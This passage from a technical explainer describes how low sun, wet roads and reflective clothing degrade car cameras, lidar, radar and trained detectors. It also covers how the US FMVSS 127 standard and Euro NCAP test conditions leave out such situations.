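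A wet road also reflects other vehicles upside down. Suppose a camera is 1.4 m above the road, and a vehicle has stopped 50 m ahead with its rear lamps 0.9 m above the road. The lamps' reflection appears on the road 50 × 1.4 ÷ (1.4 + 0.9) = about 30 m ahead. Many camera systems estimate distance from the point where an object meets the road. A system that mistook the reflected lamps for the bottom of the vehicle would place it about 20 m too close. The Japanese framework lists reflections in water as a cause of false objects and wrong positions, and the late afternoon sun as a cause of missed objects.

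### Lidar

Dry asphalt scatters some of the light from a lidar's near-infrared laser pulses back to the sensor at almost any angle. On a wet road, the water's surface reflects part of each pulse forward, away from the sensor, and some of the light that reaches the asphalt is lost on its way back out of the water.

*LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) models this loss as

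T = T₁ρT₂ ÷ (1 − ρR)

where T₁ is the share of light that enters the water, ρ the reflectivity of the road, T₂ the share that leaves the water again, and R the share that the surface sends back down. Asphalt is dark, so the lower part of the fraction is close to 1. For a lidar 1.8 m above the road, a pulse that lands 13 m ahead arrives at about 8 degrees. By the figures above, 57 per cent enters the water and 57 per cent of the returning light leaves it, so the echo has about a third of its dry strength. At 52 m, where the pulse arrives at 2 degrees, the echo has about 4 per cent.

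*Robo3D* (2023) adds artificial weather to lidar recordings and deletes a ground point once its echo falls below the sensor's noise floor. Consistent with this, *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) measured fewer ground detections in rain because puddles deflect the rays, and found that rain affects lidar much more than radar.

Light deflected by a wet road may hit the vehicle ahead and return by the same route. The lidar calculates the echo's position only from the direction in which it fired and the time that passed, so it places the echo on a straight line, below the road. A bumper half a metre above the surface then appears half a metre below it. *All Weather Perception* (2016) shows this in data from a self-driving research car, whose software estimated the ground to be lower than it was. This error can affect detection, because lidar software often separates objects from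 the road by their height above the estimated ground.

Glass and polished metal produce similar ghosts. *Mapping with Reflection* (2019) explains that a lidar records an object reflected in a window as a point behind the glass. One way to remove such ghosts is to look for the real object at the mirrored position. According to *Ghost-FWL* (2026), this works for a stationary lidar with a 360-degree view but often fails for a moving one with a narrow view, because the real object is outside that view when the ghost appears.

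#### Sunlight and retroreflectors

Lidars have filters that block most wavelengths other than their own, but sunlight includes the lidar's wavelength, and that part passes through. According to the Japanese association, strong sunlight can saturate the detector so that it cannot register an echo, while weaker sunlight raises the background level until faint echoes, such as those from a black car, are lost in it.

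Retroreflectors, such as road signs, number plates and safety vests, return light towards its source and can send too much of it back to a lidar. In many newer lidars, all the pixels share one lens. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (Gump, Henley and colleagues, 2026) describes how a very strong echo scatters inside such a sensor and spreads to pixels that point elsewhere, an effect called *blooming*. Blooming can create a phantom wall under an overhead sign or hide a child standing beneath a stop sign.

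The strong echo also distorts the lidar's measurement of the reflecting object. For *VisionSIM* (2026), researchers placed a retroreflective stop sign in front of a commercial lidar. After registering a photon, each detector element in this device cannot register another for about 11 nanoseconds. Light travels 3.3 m in that time, which corresponds to 1.65 m of range because the light travels out and back. The detector elements therefore register the earliest photons of a bright echo and miss later ones, so the sensor reports the sign as closer and dimmer than it is.

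Sources differ on how much internal reflections matter. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association leaves the noise they cause out of its test scenarios because it is infrequent, while Gump and colleagues call internal glare frequent and severe in the new compact sensors. They differ partly because the association means light from the sun, headlights and other cars' lidars, and the researchers mean the sensor's own pulse. But older scanning lidars prevented most blooming by using separate optics and firing one detector at a time in each group. Engineers recorded the widely used public datasets with such lidars, so the datasets contain little blooming, and a good score on them is weak evidence about a car with a newer lidar.

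### Radar

Car radar emits its own waves, at a wavelength of about 4 mm, roughly 4,000 times that of near-infrared light. The Japanese framework lists no effect of the sun on it. The road surface does affect it, because the waves travel between the radar and the vehicle ahead both directly and by reflecting off the road. They can take either route out and either route back, which gives four paths. Where the returning waves arrive out of step, they partly cancel and the echo weakens.

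A simplified calculation gives the distances at which the direct and road-reflected waves cancel. For a radar at height *h₁* and a reflecting point at height *h₂*, a distance *D* apart, the route via the road is longer than the direct route by about 2*h₁h₂* ÷ *D*. Reflection at such a shallow angle also inverts the wave, so the two waves cancel when the extra length is a whole number of wavelengths. If both heights are 0.5 m and the wavelength is 3.9 mm, this happens at about 128, 64 and 43 m, and at other, shorter distances. Real vehicles reflect from many heights at once and real roads reflect imperfectly, so the echo weakens at these distances but does not vanish.

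The framework rates the effect as small for ordinary asphalt and medium for puddles. In its test for road-surface reflections, a car drives at constant speed toward a stationary vehicle in its lane, as in the running example.

Radar has trouble with strong reflectors too. An echo's power falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object twice as far away returns a sixteenth as much. The power also depends on the object's size, material, shape and orientation. The echo from a large vehicle can mask the echo from a motorcycle next to it, and a metal pole can mask a pedestrian in front of it. A stopped vehicle is harder to pick out than a moving one because it has the same speed relative to the radar as the signs, barriers and manhole covers around it.

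Radar waves also bounce off guardrails and tunnel walls, which can make a false "ghost" of a real car appear. According to *Ghost Points Matter* (2025), the ghost and the real car lie at mirrored positions on either side of the reflecting surface, so a car in a tunnel can appear outside the road. *DoGFlow* (2025) adds that when direct and reflected waves overlap, the radar can assign contradictory speeds to points on the same vehicle.

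### Tests on real cars

Track test results are less clear-cut than the physics. In July 2020, researchers tested two production cars with Level 2 assistance on a track in Ohio for the US Federal Highway Administration. One car relied on a single forward camera for steering, the other had eight cameras, and both had a forward radar. *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3* (Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz) reports the results on a dry road by day, a wet road with sun glare by day, and a wet road with bright lamps at night.

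No condition had a consistent effect. In one test, a line of barrels guided the car into the next lane. The car with one camera never detected them, even on a dry road. The results for the car with eight cameras, together with those of a second test in which painted lines closed a lane, were as follows:

| Completed runs | Dry, day | Wet with glare, day | Wet with glare, night |
|---|---|---|---|
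| Barrels, eight cameras | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Lane closure, one camera | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 9 |
| Lane closure, eight cameras | 0 of 10 | 9 of 9, slightly over the line | 9 of 9 |

Both cars did better on the wet road by day than on the dry one, but the test did not include a low sun, so it does not show that wet roads and sun glare are harmless. The wet daytime runs took place between 11 a.m. and 2 p.m. in early July, when the sun over Ohio is more than 50 degrees high. By the geometry above, the sun's reflection in the wet road is then about a metre in front of the camera, usually out of view, and contains only 2 or 3 per cent of the sun's light.

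The night results with the barrels look more serious, but the researchers did not test a dry road at night, so these runs cannot show whether the water, the lamps or the darkness made the difference. The tests also measured steering around barrels and lines, which is a different task from detecting a stopped vehicle.

In a test by the American Automobile Association, cars drove towards a stationary vehicle while testers sprayed water at the windscreen in front of the camera. The cars hit the vehicle in 33 per cent of runs at 56 km/h, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Drops on the glass bend the light before it reaches the lens, so the result does not carry over to a clean windscreen above a wet road.

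### One cause, several sensors

The Japanese framework rates how strongly each condition can disturb each kind of sensor. The ratings are engineering judgements about mechanisms and do not measure how often a car misses something.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun shining into the sensor | Medium: missed objects | Great: missed and false objects | No effect listed |
| Puddle | Great: false objects, wrong positions | Great: false objects | Medium: missed and false objects |
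| Heavy rain in the air | Great: missed objects | Great: missed and false objects | Medium: missed and false objects |

In the running example, suppose the sun is 2 degrees high and slightly to one side of the lane. The camera shortens its exposure because of the sun and its reflection, which turns the stopped vehicle into a silhouette. Scattered light then removes much of the remaining contrast. On perfectly still water, the sun's reflection would stay 40 m ahead of the car, and the stopped vehicle would appear beside it only when the car was 40 m away. Ripples stretch the reflection into a streak that reaches further, so the vehicle stays beside it for longer. This matters because the detector has to find the vehicle while the car still has room to stop. From 80 km/h, the car needs about 50 m if it brakes at half the acceleration of gravity, a plausible value for a wet road. How far the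 detector's score drops depends on what it learned in training.

The sun would also raise the background noise of a lidar on the same car. The lidar would lose some points on the ground and register others below the road. The vehicle's number plate would return a strong echo, which makes the vehicle easier to detect but may cause blooming. The sun doesn't affect the radar, but the wet road weakens the vehicle's radar echo at certain distances, and the echo is harder to tell from the background because the vehicle is stationary.

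This undermines a common argument for using several sensors, which assumes that their errors are independent. If they were, a camera and a lidar that each miss one vehicle in 100 would both miss the same vehicle only once in 10,000. As an invented example, suppose low sun over a wet road makes up 1 per cent of driving. In those conditions, the camera misses half of all vehicles and the lidar misses a fifth. In all other driving, each misses one in 1,000.

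- On average the camera misses 0.6 per cent of vehicles and the lidar 0.3 per cent. Multiplying the two averages predicts that both miss about 18 vehicles in a million.
- In fact both miss about 1,000 in a million, because 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001. That is 56 times as many, and nearly all the misses fall in the 1 per cent of driving with a low sun over a wet road.

The second sensor still helps, since the camera alone would miss about 6,000 in a million. Radar would help more in low sun, because sunlight does not disturb it.

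Under the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's rules, testers combine two disturbances for a sensor only if the physics suggests that they amplify each other. For a car with several sensors, testers pool the scenarios chosen for each sensor and run the whole system through them. Read literally, these rules could miss a case in which the sun disturbs the camera while the wet road disturbs the radar, because the two effects do not amplify each other in any single sensor.

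### What better sensors can recover

Sensors with a high dynamic range (HDR) reduce saturation. Some combine short exposures, which preserve the bright areas, with long ones, which preserve the dark areas. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) points out that anything that moves between the exposures comes out blurred or doubled. Other designs capture the full range in a single exposure. The prototype in *Anti-Aliasing Snapshot HDR Imaging Using Non-Regular Sensing* (2026) mixes large and small pixels and extends the dynamic range fourfold, or by 12 dB.

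The same work notes that modern cameras are already close to the physical limit in dark areas, where only pixels that collect more light can reduce the noise. A wider range also does not reduce light scattered in the lens, so a car maker that buys a better sensor may then be limited by the lens. Sensors can also fall short of their specifications. *Performance investigation of cameras using HDR sensors for daylight glare evaluations* tested two cameras indoors and found that one had a much smaller usable range than specified, while the other produced noise in dark areas when there was intense glare nearby.

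Better coatings and a clean windscreen reduce scattering at its source. Polarising filters reduce reflections from wet roads, but they help much less when the sun is low. Fresnel's equations show that water reflects almost no vertically polarised light when the sun is about 37 degrees high, so a filter that passes only this light removes almost all of the reflection. With the sun at 8 degrees, the filter lowers the reflectance from 43 to 32 per cent, and at 2 degrees only from 80 to 75 per cent. It also blocks half the light from the rest of the scene. A polarisation camera can still help software recognise wet surfaces. Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt describes a European project that set out to develop one for bad weather, along with a new lidar and radar.

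Software can remove some glare after an image is captured. *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to correct glare and lens blur together. An earlier method trained only on blur had failed on images with glare. However, a saturated pixel has the same value whether the scene was slightly too bright or a thousand times too bright, so a network can only estimate the missing detail from the surrounding image.

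Even where no pixel is saturated, glare adds noise that makes a vehicle harder to distinguish from the road. Light arrives as individual photons, and a count of *N* photons varies at random by about √*N*. If the units in the earlier example are photons, the road's count of 100 varies by about 10, which is small next to the difference of 50 between road and vehicle. Glare adds 400 photons, and the new count of 500 varies by about 22. Subtracting 400 restores the average brightness but leaves the larger variation, so the vehicle's outline stays less certain. Averaging over many pixels helps with a large, nearby vehicle but much less with a small or distant one, which covers fewer pixels.

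Lidar designers face the same limit with blooming, the glare caused when light from a strong echo spreads inside the sensor. Gump and colleagues measure this spread, predict the glare from each strong echo, and keep the echoes that exceed the prediction. In their experiments, this removed much of the false structure and preserved the real objects. But if the echo from a child under a stop sign is weaker than the random variation in the sign's glare, the method can't reliably distinguish the child from the glare.

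## Why a trained detector fails in conditions it has not learned

The manufacturer's first premise was that a detector that does well in tested conditions does nearly as well in similar untested ones. Engineers can often check such a claim about ordinary software by reading the code. But a detector's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from them how it will score a stopped vehicle beside a bright reflection. The premise therefore needs evidence from tests.

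### Missing and misused information

Sometimes the image contains no trace of another vehicle, for example because glare has saturated every pixel on and around it. The car then needs a different sensor, lens or camera position rather than better training. In other cases the vehicle is visible, perhaps as a silhouette, but the detector gives it a low score, even though a detector with different weights could have found it in the same image.

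When a detector misses a vehicle, engineers can check whether the image contained enough information to find it by running other detectors on the image or showing it to a person. If any of them finds the vehicle reliably, the information was there. If they all miss it, the information may be missing, or they may share a weakness. Many real images contain only a faint, noisy outline of the vehicle, which some detectors use better than others.

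### What the training data leave open

During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on labelled images, measures its errors and changes the weights slightly to reduce them. The held-out images used for testing usually come from the same cameras and test drives, so conditions missing from those recordings affect neither the training nor the test score. *Distribution shift* is a difference between these data and the data the detector receives in use. It occurs even with familiar objects, such as an ordinary car against a low sun, if the recordings contain few such scenes.

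Shift does the most damage when a detector relies on a cue that worked in the training data but fails elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues call this shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). In their simplest experiment, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared in two opposite corners and the moons in the other two. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but failed when the shapes changed places, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

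An invented calculation shows how a held-out test can miss this. Suppose a detector scores a vehicle by two cues, its outline (*o*) and the details of its rear, such as the window and number plate (*d*). Each cue is 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is not, and training sets the weight *w*:

score = *w* × *d* + (1 − *w*) × *o*

In the training images, every vehicle shows both cues and empty road shows neither. Any *w* between 0 and 1 then gives vehicles a score of 1 and empty road a score of 0, so all these values perform equally well in training and on a held-out test. Against a low sun, the outline remains but the details fade, and the vehicle's score becomes 1 − *w*. A detector with *w* = 0.2 still gives the vehicle 0.8, but one with *w* = 0.8 gives it only 0.2, which is below the running example's threshold of 0.3, so the software discards the box.

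In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs, varying only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. They also tested 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, that shared their initial training on about 300 million images and differed only in the final stage of training. Both groups then classified artificially degraded versions of the test photographs.

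| Test photographs | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT, mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

Distribution shift made every copy much less accurate on most of the degraded photographs. The spread in accuracy between copies of ResNet-50 was also more than 20 times as large on pixelated photographs as on unaltered ones. A copy's accuracy on unaltered photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on degraded ones, so picking the best of the 50 by held-out accuracy would have been close to a random choice for pixelated images. The drop in accuracy that all copies shared was still far larger than the differences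 between them. Underspecification therefore explains why held-out accuracy cannot identify the more robust copies, but not why all of them did badly.

Another of their experiments is closer to a car maker's situation because it involved a new camera. They tested ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. A manufacturer that changes its camera supplier but keeps the trained detector would have to check for the same effect.

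D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a shortcut improves the held-out score. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so the model with the best score had to use them. Developers would have had to change the data, because training more copies of the model would not have helped.

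End-to-end driving systems, which plan a path directly from sensor data, also learn from recordings and may have more opportunities to learn shortcuts. For example, a car that is slowing down usually keeps slowing down, so a system that receives the car's own speed could do well on recorded drives by continuing what the car was already doing, with little use of the camera. Measurements on standalone detectors cannot show how often this happens.

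### The reflective-clothing experiment

The pedestrian braking of two production cars failed when the pedestrian's clothes were changed. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 models for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that rates cars. All three used one or more forward cameras, and two also had radar.

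Each car drove at 40 km/h towards a crosswalk at night while an adult dummy crossed from the near or the far side. The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, black clothing with a reflective running jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and joints. Light towers provided an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux. US authorities recommend 20 lux for crosswalks. The cars used low beams in all these combinations. The researchers also tested the black clothing with high beams and no other light.

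The table shows the average reduction in speed before impact with low beams. A reduction of 100 per cent means the car did not hit the dummy.

| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None at 0 lux, some at 10 and 20 lux | 30%, 31% and 84% at 0, 10 and 20 lux | 100% |
| White | None at 0 lux, more than 40% at 10 and 20 lux | About 34%, with little change | 100% |
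| Black with reflective jacket | None | 53%, 58% and 62% at 0, 10 and 20 lux | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | None | None | 100% in all runs but one |

With high beams on and the dummy in black clothing, the Honda slowed by 40 per cent and the Mazda by 68 per cent. Over the whole experiment, the Honda hit the dummy in 84 per cent of 55 runs, the Mazda in 88 per cent of 59, and the Subaru in one of 53 (2 per cent). The researchers chose the conditions and stopped repeating a condition once a car's response was consistent, so these percentages are not crash rates.

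IIHS had earlier rated the Honda's night-time pedestrian braking "advanced" and the Subaru's "superior", the top grade, according to the insurance news site Carrier Management. The dummies in that test wore black shirts and blue trousers. The Honda's good result did not carry over to the same kind of dummy in different clothes.

Nobody has established why the strips had this effect. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the strips as separate pieces and failed to recognise a complete human form, which would mean it misused the information it had. But the strips also reflect headlight beams straight back to the car, and a camera that shortens its exposure in response would record the black clothing as even darker, leaving the software with less information. The Subaru's success does not settle the question, because it used its own cameras. Engineers would need the images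 from the Honda and the Mazda to find out.

Strips on black clothing are also unlike the clothing of most road workers, who wear them on bright fluorescent material. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes tests with such workwear on four newer cars, again at 40 km/h. In the night tests, each car made five runs in each outfit with low beams and no street lighting:

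| Collisions avoided at night | Ordinary clothing | High-visibility workwear |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The Honda braked in three of five runs with ordinary clothing and in none of five with the workwear, although the totals, 12 of 20 and 13 of 20, suggest that the workwear helped slightly or made no difference. If clothing had no effect, all three of the Honda's reactions would fall in the ordinary-clothing runs by chance about once in 12 tries. This is weak evidence by itself, but another Honda had shown a similar pattern in the IIHS experiment. In daylight, none of the four cars did worse with the workwear, which suggests that the problem depends on how the workwear looks in headlights.

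### Detectors in rain, fog and poor light

The car tests measure whether a vehicle brakes, but they do not isolate the detector's performance. Researchers can do that by running several detectors on the same images.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested five detectors trained on the same public collection of photographs. A simulated car approached a stop sign at 48 km/h in about 2,000 combinations of weather, light and obstructions. The researchers required the detectors' average confidence to reach 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 m away, its stopping distance on a dry road. In clear conditions, the average reached that level well before that point. Fog and a "low sun altitude" harmed performance the most.

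The second finding is mainly about darkness. In the first and more systematic round, the sun stood at 57, 23 or −10 degrees, the last of which is below the horizon. The paper's example of sun glare also uses −10 degrees, together with a stop sign in altered colours, so it does not show how a real low sun affects a detector.

Several of the paper's most serious failures combine bad weather with a parked ambulance that partly hides the sign. The ambulance explains most of the delay in detection. In clear weather with the ambulance present, the detector's average confidence passed 0.75 only about 13.5 m from the sign, 12 m closer than required. In heavy rain with some cloud and the sun at the same height, it passed 0.75 at 11 to 12 m, so the rain shortened the detection distance by roughly another 2 m.

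The team also made two drives with a real camera and a person standing in front of the sign. At 16 km/h, the average confidence stayed high from 28 to 12 m, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 m, and then recovered. At 40 km/h, confidence was near zero at the stopping distance of 19 m and passed 0.75 only at about 13 m. The drives confirm that confidence can be unstable on real images, but they provide little evidence about rain or fog because neither tested weather.

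In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) used software to add weather and lighting effects to 100 real photographs. They increased each effect in steps of 2.5 per cent until a detector's result changed. Faster R-CNN's result stayed the same until the effects reached 72 per cent of full strength, on average across seven effects, compared with about 43 per cent for the two versions of the YOLO detector and 40 per cent for Detectron2. The newer YOLO version withstood sun flare up to 53 per cent of full strength, rain up to 40 per cent and shadows up to 20 per cent.

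These figures are useful for ranking detectors but not for setting a limit for driving, because nobody has matched the software's scale to millimetres of rain or metres of visibility. The confidence of all the detectors also dropped suddenly at the same strengths of rain and snow, which the researchers attribute to how the software draws the weather.

### Reliable detection distance

Whether a car can brake in time depends partly on how far away a vehicle is when the detector finds it. Developers often summarise a detector's performance by its average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. A vehicle missed at 200 m lowers this score as much as one missed at 20 m, although the car may not need to react to the farther one for several seconds.

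Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, propose a measure in metres. They give each detection a quality *y*, which is its confidence multiplied by the overlap between the detected box and the true one. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is the greatest distance *x* at which the quality is likely enough to exceed a chosen minimum:

PCD = max { *x* : P(*y* > *y*₀) > *p*₀ }

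Here *y*₀ is the minimum quality and *p*₀ is the required probability. To estimate the probability of meeting that minimum, the researchers fit a curve to the average quality at each distance and measure the scatter around it. They model the scatter as a normal distribution whose width can change with distance.

Suppose that *y*₀ is 0.5 and *p*₀ is 0.9. At 60 m, detector A's quality averages 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and detector B's averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The quality exceeds 0.5 in 77 per cent of A's images and 98 per cent of B's. Because *p*₀ requires 90 per cent, only B is reliable at 60 m, although A has the higher average quality.

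To test the measure, the researchers drove a car with a camera towards a parked red saloon and a pedestrian dummy on a test track in Virginia. The images are real, but the rain came from sprinkler towers. *Perception Characteristics Distance* gives the rainfall rate as 64 mm an hour, while its supplement gives 20 and 40 mm. The following distances, from the supplement, are for the saloon, and each is an average over many choices of *y*₀ and *p*₀.

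| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, street lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 m | 57 m | 4 m | 5 m |
| Grounding DINO | 93 m | 87 m | 30 m | 34 m |
| YOLOX | 73 m | 52 m | 24 m | 32 m |
| DyHead | 71 m | 66 m | 22 m | 37 m |
| GLIP | 60 m | 43 m | 37 m | 34 m |

Of the five detectors, the best and worst on a clear day swapped places on a rainy night. A manufacturer that chose by the clear-day result would have picked the one that lost 96 per cent of its range. All five received the same images, so whenever GLIP found the car and Deformable DETR missed it, the image contained enough information to detect it.

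Grounding DINO and GLIP, large models trained on images paired with text, had the longest ranges on the rainy night. Their broad training seems to have helped, but Grounding DINO still lost 68 per cent of its clear-day range and GLIP lost 38 per cent. The track tests used only one car, and the researchers did not retrain any of the detectors for driving. A car maker's own detector, trained on night recordings, could do better. The researchers also did not test on a clear night, so they cannot separate the effect of rain from that of darkness.

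Detection distance and the usual scores broadly agreed in 11 of the 16 comparisons, which also covered the dummy and a second kind of model. They disagreed on the rainy night, when DyHead had a higher average precision than GLIP (0.36 against 0.29, counting boxes that overlap the true one by at least half), but GLIP detected the car reliably from much farther away.

A car travelling at 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and 51 m on a slippery wet road, according to a formula that Vassilev and colleagues use. Rain therefore increases the stopping distance and also reduces the distance at which the detector is reliable. On the rainy night, every average distance in the table is shorter than the 51 m the car needs to stop.

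The choice of *p*₀ can change the result greatly. Jiang and colleagues suggest values of about 0.1 to 0.3 for emergency braking for pedestrians, since early detection matters more than precision. But some brakes engage only after several consecutive scans agree. If three images in a row must pass, each with an independent probability of 0.3, all three pass only 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent at a probability of 0.9. Successive images are not independent in practice, but a low *p*₀ can still make a detector look more useful than it would be for such a brake.

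The formula also gives only the greatest distance that meets the condition. A detector that is reliable at 28 m but loses the object at 10 m, as happened in one of the real drives towards the stop sign, could still have a PCD of 28 m. Engineers would need to check separately that detection continues as the car approaches the object.

### Why confidence can stay high

A driver might expect a detector to be less confident in an unfamiliar scene. Usually nothing in the calculation ensures this. Many detectors add up the evidence for an object as a number *z* and convert it into a score:

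confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

If *z* is 3, the confidence is 0.95. Suppose a wet road reflects the tail lamps of a distant vehicle, and the reflection produces the same pattern inside the network as real tail lamps. The reflection then also produces a *z* of 3, and the detector reports a vehicle on empty asphalt with a confidence of 0.95. The formula has no term for how much the scene differs from the training images.

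Developers can *calibrate* the confidence scores so that, for example, about 80 per cent of detections scored 0.8 are correct. This works for data similar to the data they used for calibration. In the retina experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, two copies of the model had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

Pettersen and Zhu found a similar pattern when they brightened their photographs. The two YOLO detectors' results first changed at about a quarter of full strength on average, but their average confidence hardly changed over most of the range. Shadows and sun flare also had little effect on average confidence. Not every changed result was an error. The researchers compared only the most confident detection in each image, so a detector that switched from one real car to another could be counted as failing. The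 findings still suggest that a stable confidence score is poor evidence that a detector's results are stable.

Several detectors can agree and all be wrong. In the real drive at 40 km/h, all five detectors in the study by Vassilev and colleagues missed the partly hidden stop sign at the stopping distance, and their scores hardly differed. A missed object is also harder to notice than a false detection, because the later stages receive no low score that could indicate an error.

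### What more varied training data can fix

Manufacturers could respond by training their detectors on more images with low sun, rain and unusual clothing. There is good evidence that known weaknesses can shrink. In 2019, AAA tested earlier versions of the four cars at night, and none avoided the dummy in any of 16 runs. The newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20. Manufacturers had changed both hardware and software between the tests, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from training data.

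Pettersen and Zhu studied training more directly, using a university racing team's traffic-cone detectors. The team trained its original detector further on images with artificial weather and lighting, and added images of orange cones, which had been rare. The average strength of weather or lighting effect needed to change the detector's result rose from 83.9 to 89.6 per cent. For sun flare it rose from 65 to 92.5 per cent, and for brightness from 86.7 to 100 per cent. For rain and darkness it rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

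The original detector withstood snow at 72.4 per cent of full strength, but the best of the three retrained versions withstood only 69.7 per cent. The two later versions, one of which had also learned from real images of bad weather, did slightly worse overall than the first. The researchers suspect *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. The gains from retraining may be smaller on the road than in the test, because both the test and much of the extra training used artificial effects.

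A larger, more varied training set does not remove underspecification either. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on degraded photographs, but the accuracy of its copies still varied about 20 times as much on photographs with changed contrast as on unaltered ones. Adding images narrows the choice between possible detectors only if those detectors give different results on the new images. In the invented calculation, a few silhouettes in the training set would have lowered *w*, but a million more pictures of well-lit vehicles would not have changed it.

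Developers therefore have to know which images they lack. They might easily guess that they need images with low sun, but it took an experiment to show that reflective strips could keep two cars from braking at all. Vassilev and colleagues add that collecting and labelling real images is slow and expensive, and that training on artificial ones can make a detector worse on real roads. Even well-chosen new images can improve detection in one condition and worsen it in another, as the snow results show, so developers have to repeat the tests for each condition after every round of training.

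## Which conditions the official tests leave out

The manufacturer's second premise was that the tests include the conditions that matter. This is easiest to check for official tests, because their rules are public. The main American and European tests both test whether a car brakes for a stopped vehicle, as in the running example, but only on a dry road, and their rules forbid driving into a low sun.

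### The US standard

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) sets the requirements for automatic emergency braking. A car must avoid a stationary vehicle ahead from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h without help from the driver (Code of Federal Regulations, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*). Other tests use slower or braking vehicles, and adult and child dummies.

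Section S6 of the standard lists the test conditions. The track must be dry, with no rain or snow falling and no fog or smoke that affects visibility. The sensors and the windscreen in front of them must be clean. By day, testers may not drive towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of the car's axis. At night, they may not drive towards a low moon.

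The sun rule leaves out a good deal of ordinary driving. When the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon, the rule excludes any heading within 25 degrees of directly towards or directly away from it. That is 100 of the 360 degrees, or about 28 per cent of all headings. In Anchorage, Alaska, the sun stays below 15 degrees even at noon from early November to early February, so a car driving due south at midday is outside the test conditions for three months.

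The standard also leaves out light levels between daylight and darkness. Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux on the track, and dark tests no more than 0.2 lux. Dusk falls between these limits, and so does a crosswalk lit at the 20 lux that US authorities recommend. The tests with a vehicle ahead take place only in daylight.

The standard's braking requirement, like its tests, covers only these conditions. It requires the system to operate "under the conditions specified in S6". On a literal reading, a car that never detects a stopped vehicle against a low sun can still comply. In that situation, the standard requires only certain warnings to the driver, for instance about a blocked sensor. The law on safety defects, under which Tesla recalled Autopilot, still applies.

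The tests for needless braking are even narrower, with only two scenes, a steel plate lying on the road and a gap between two parked vehicles, again on a dry track in daylight. No bridge or sign may hang over the track. Truck drivers have described false braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass, according to *NHTSA*, a report in the trucking magazine Land Line. FMVSS 127 does not cover heavy trucks, but its tests could not reveal the same fault in a car.

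No manufacturer has to meet the standard yet. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 with a deadline of 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that an industry association challenged it in court in January 2025 and that the case has been on hold since February 2025. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031. The 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the proposal, although the title of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final.

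CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that NHTSA cited preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which braking systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. According to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, the proposal also clarifies the tolerances for test speeds and adds a procedure to check that a system can detect a malfunction. Neither report mentions changes to the rules on sun and rain.

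### Euro NCAP and the UN regulation

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, gives new cars star ratings to guide buyers. Its tests are not a legal requirement, but many manufacturers design for them. The conditions in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), version 1.2 of July 2026, resemble the American ones:

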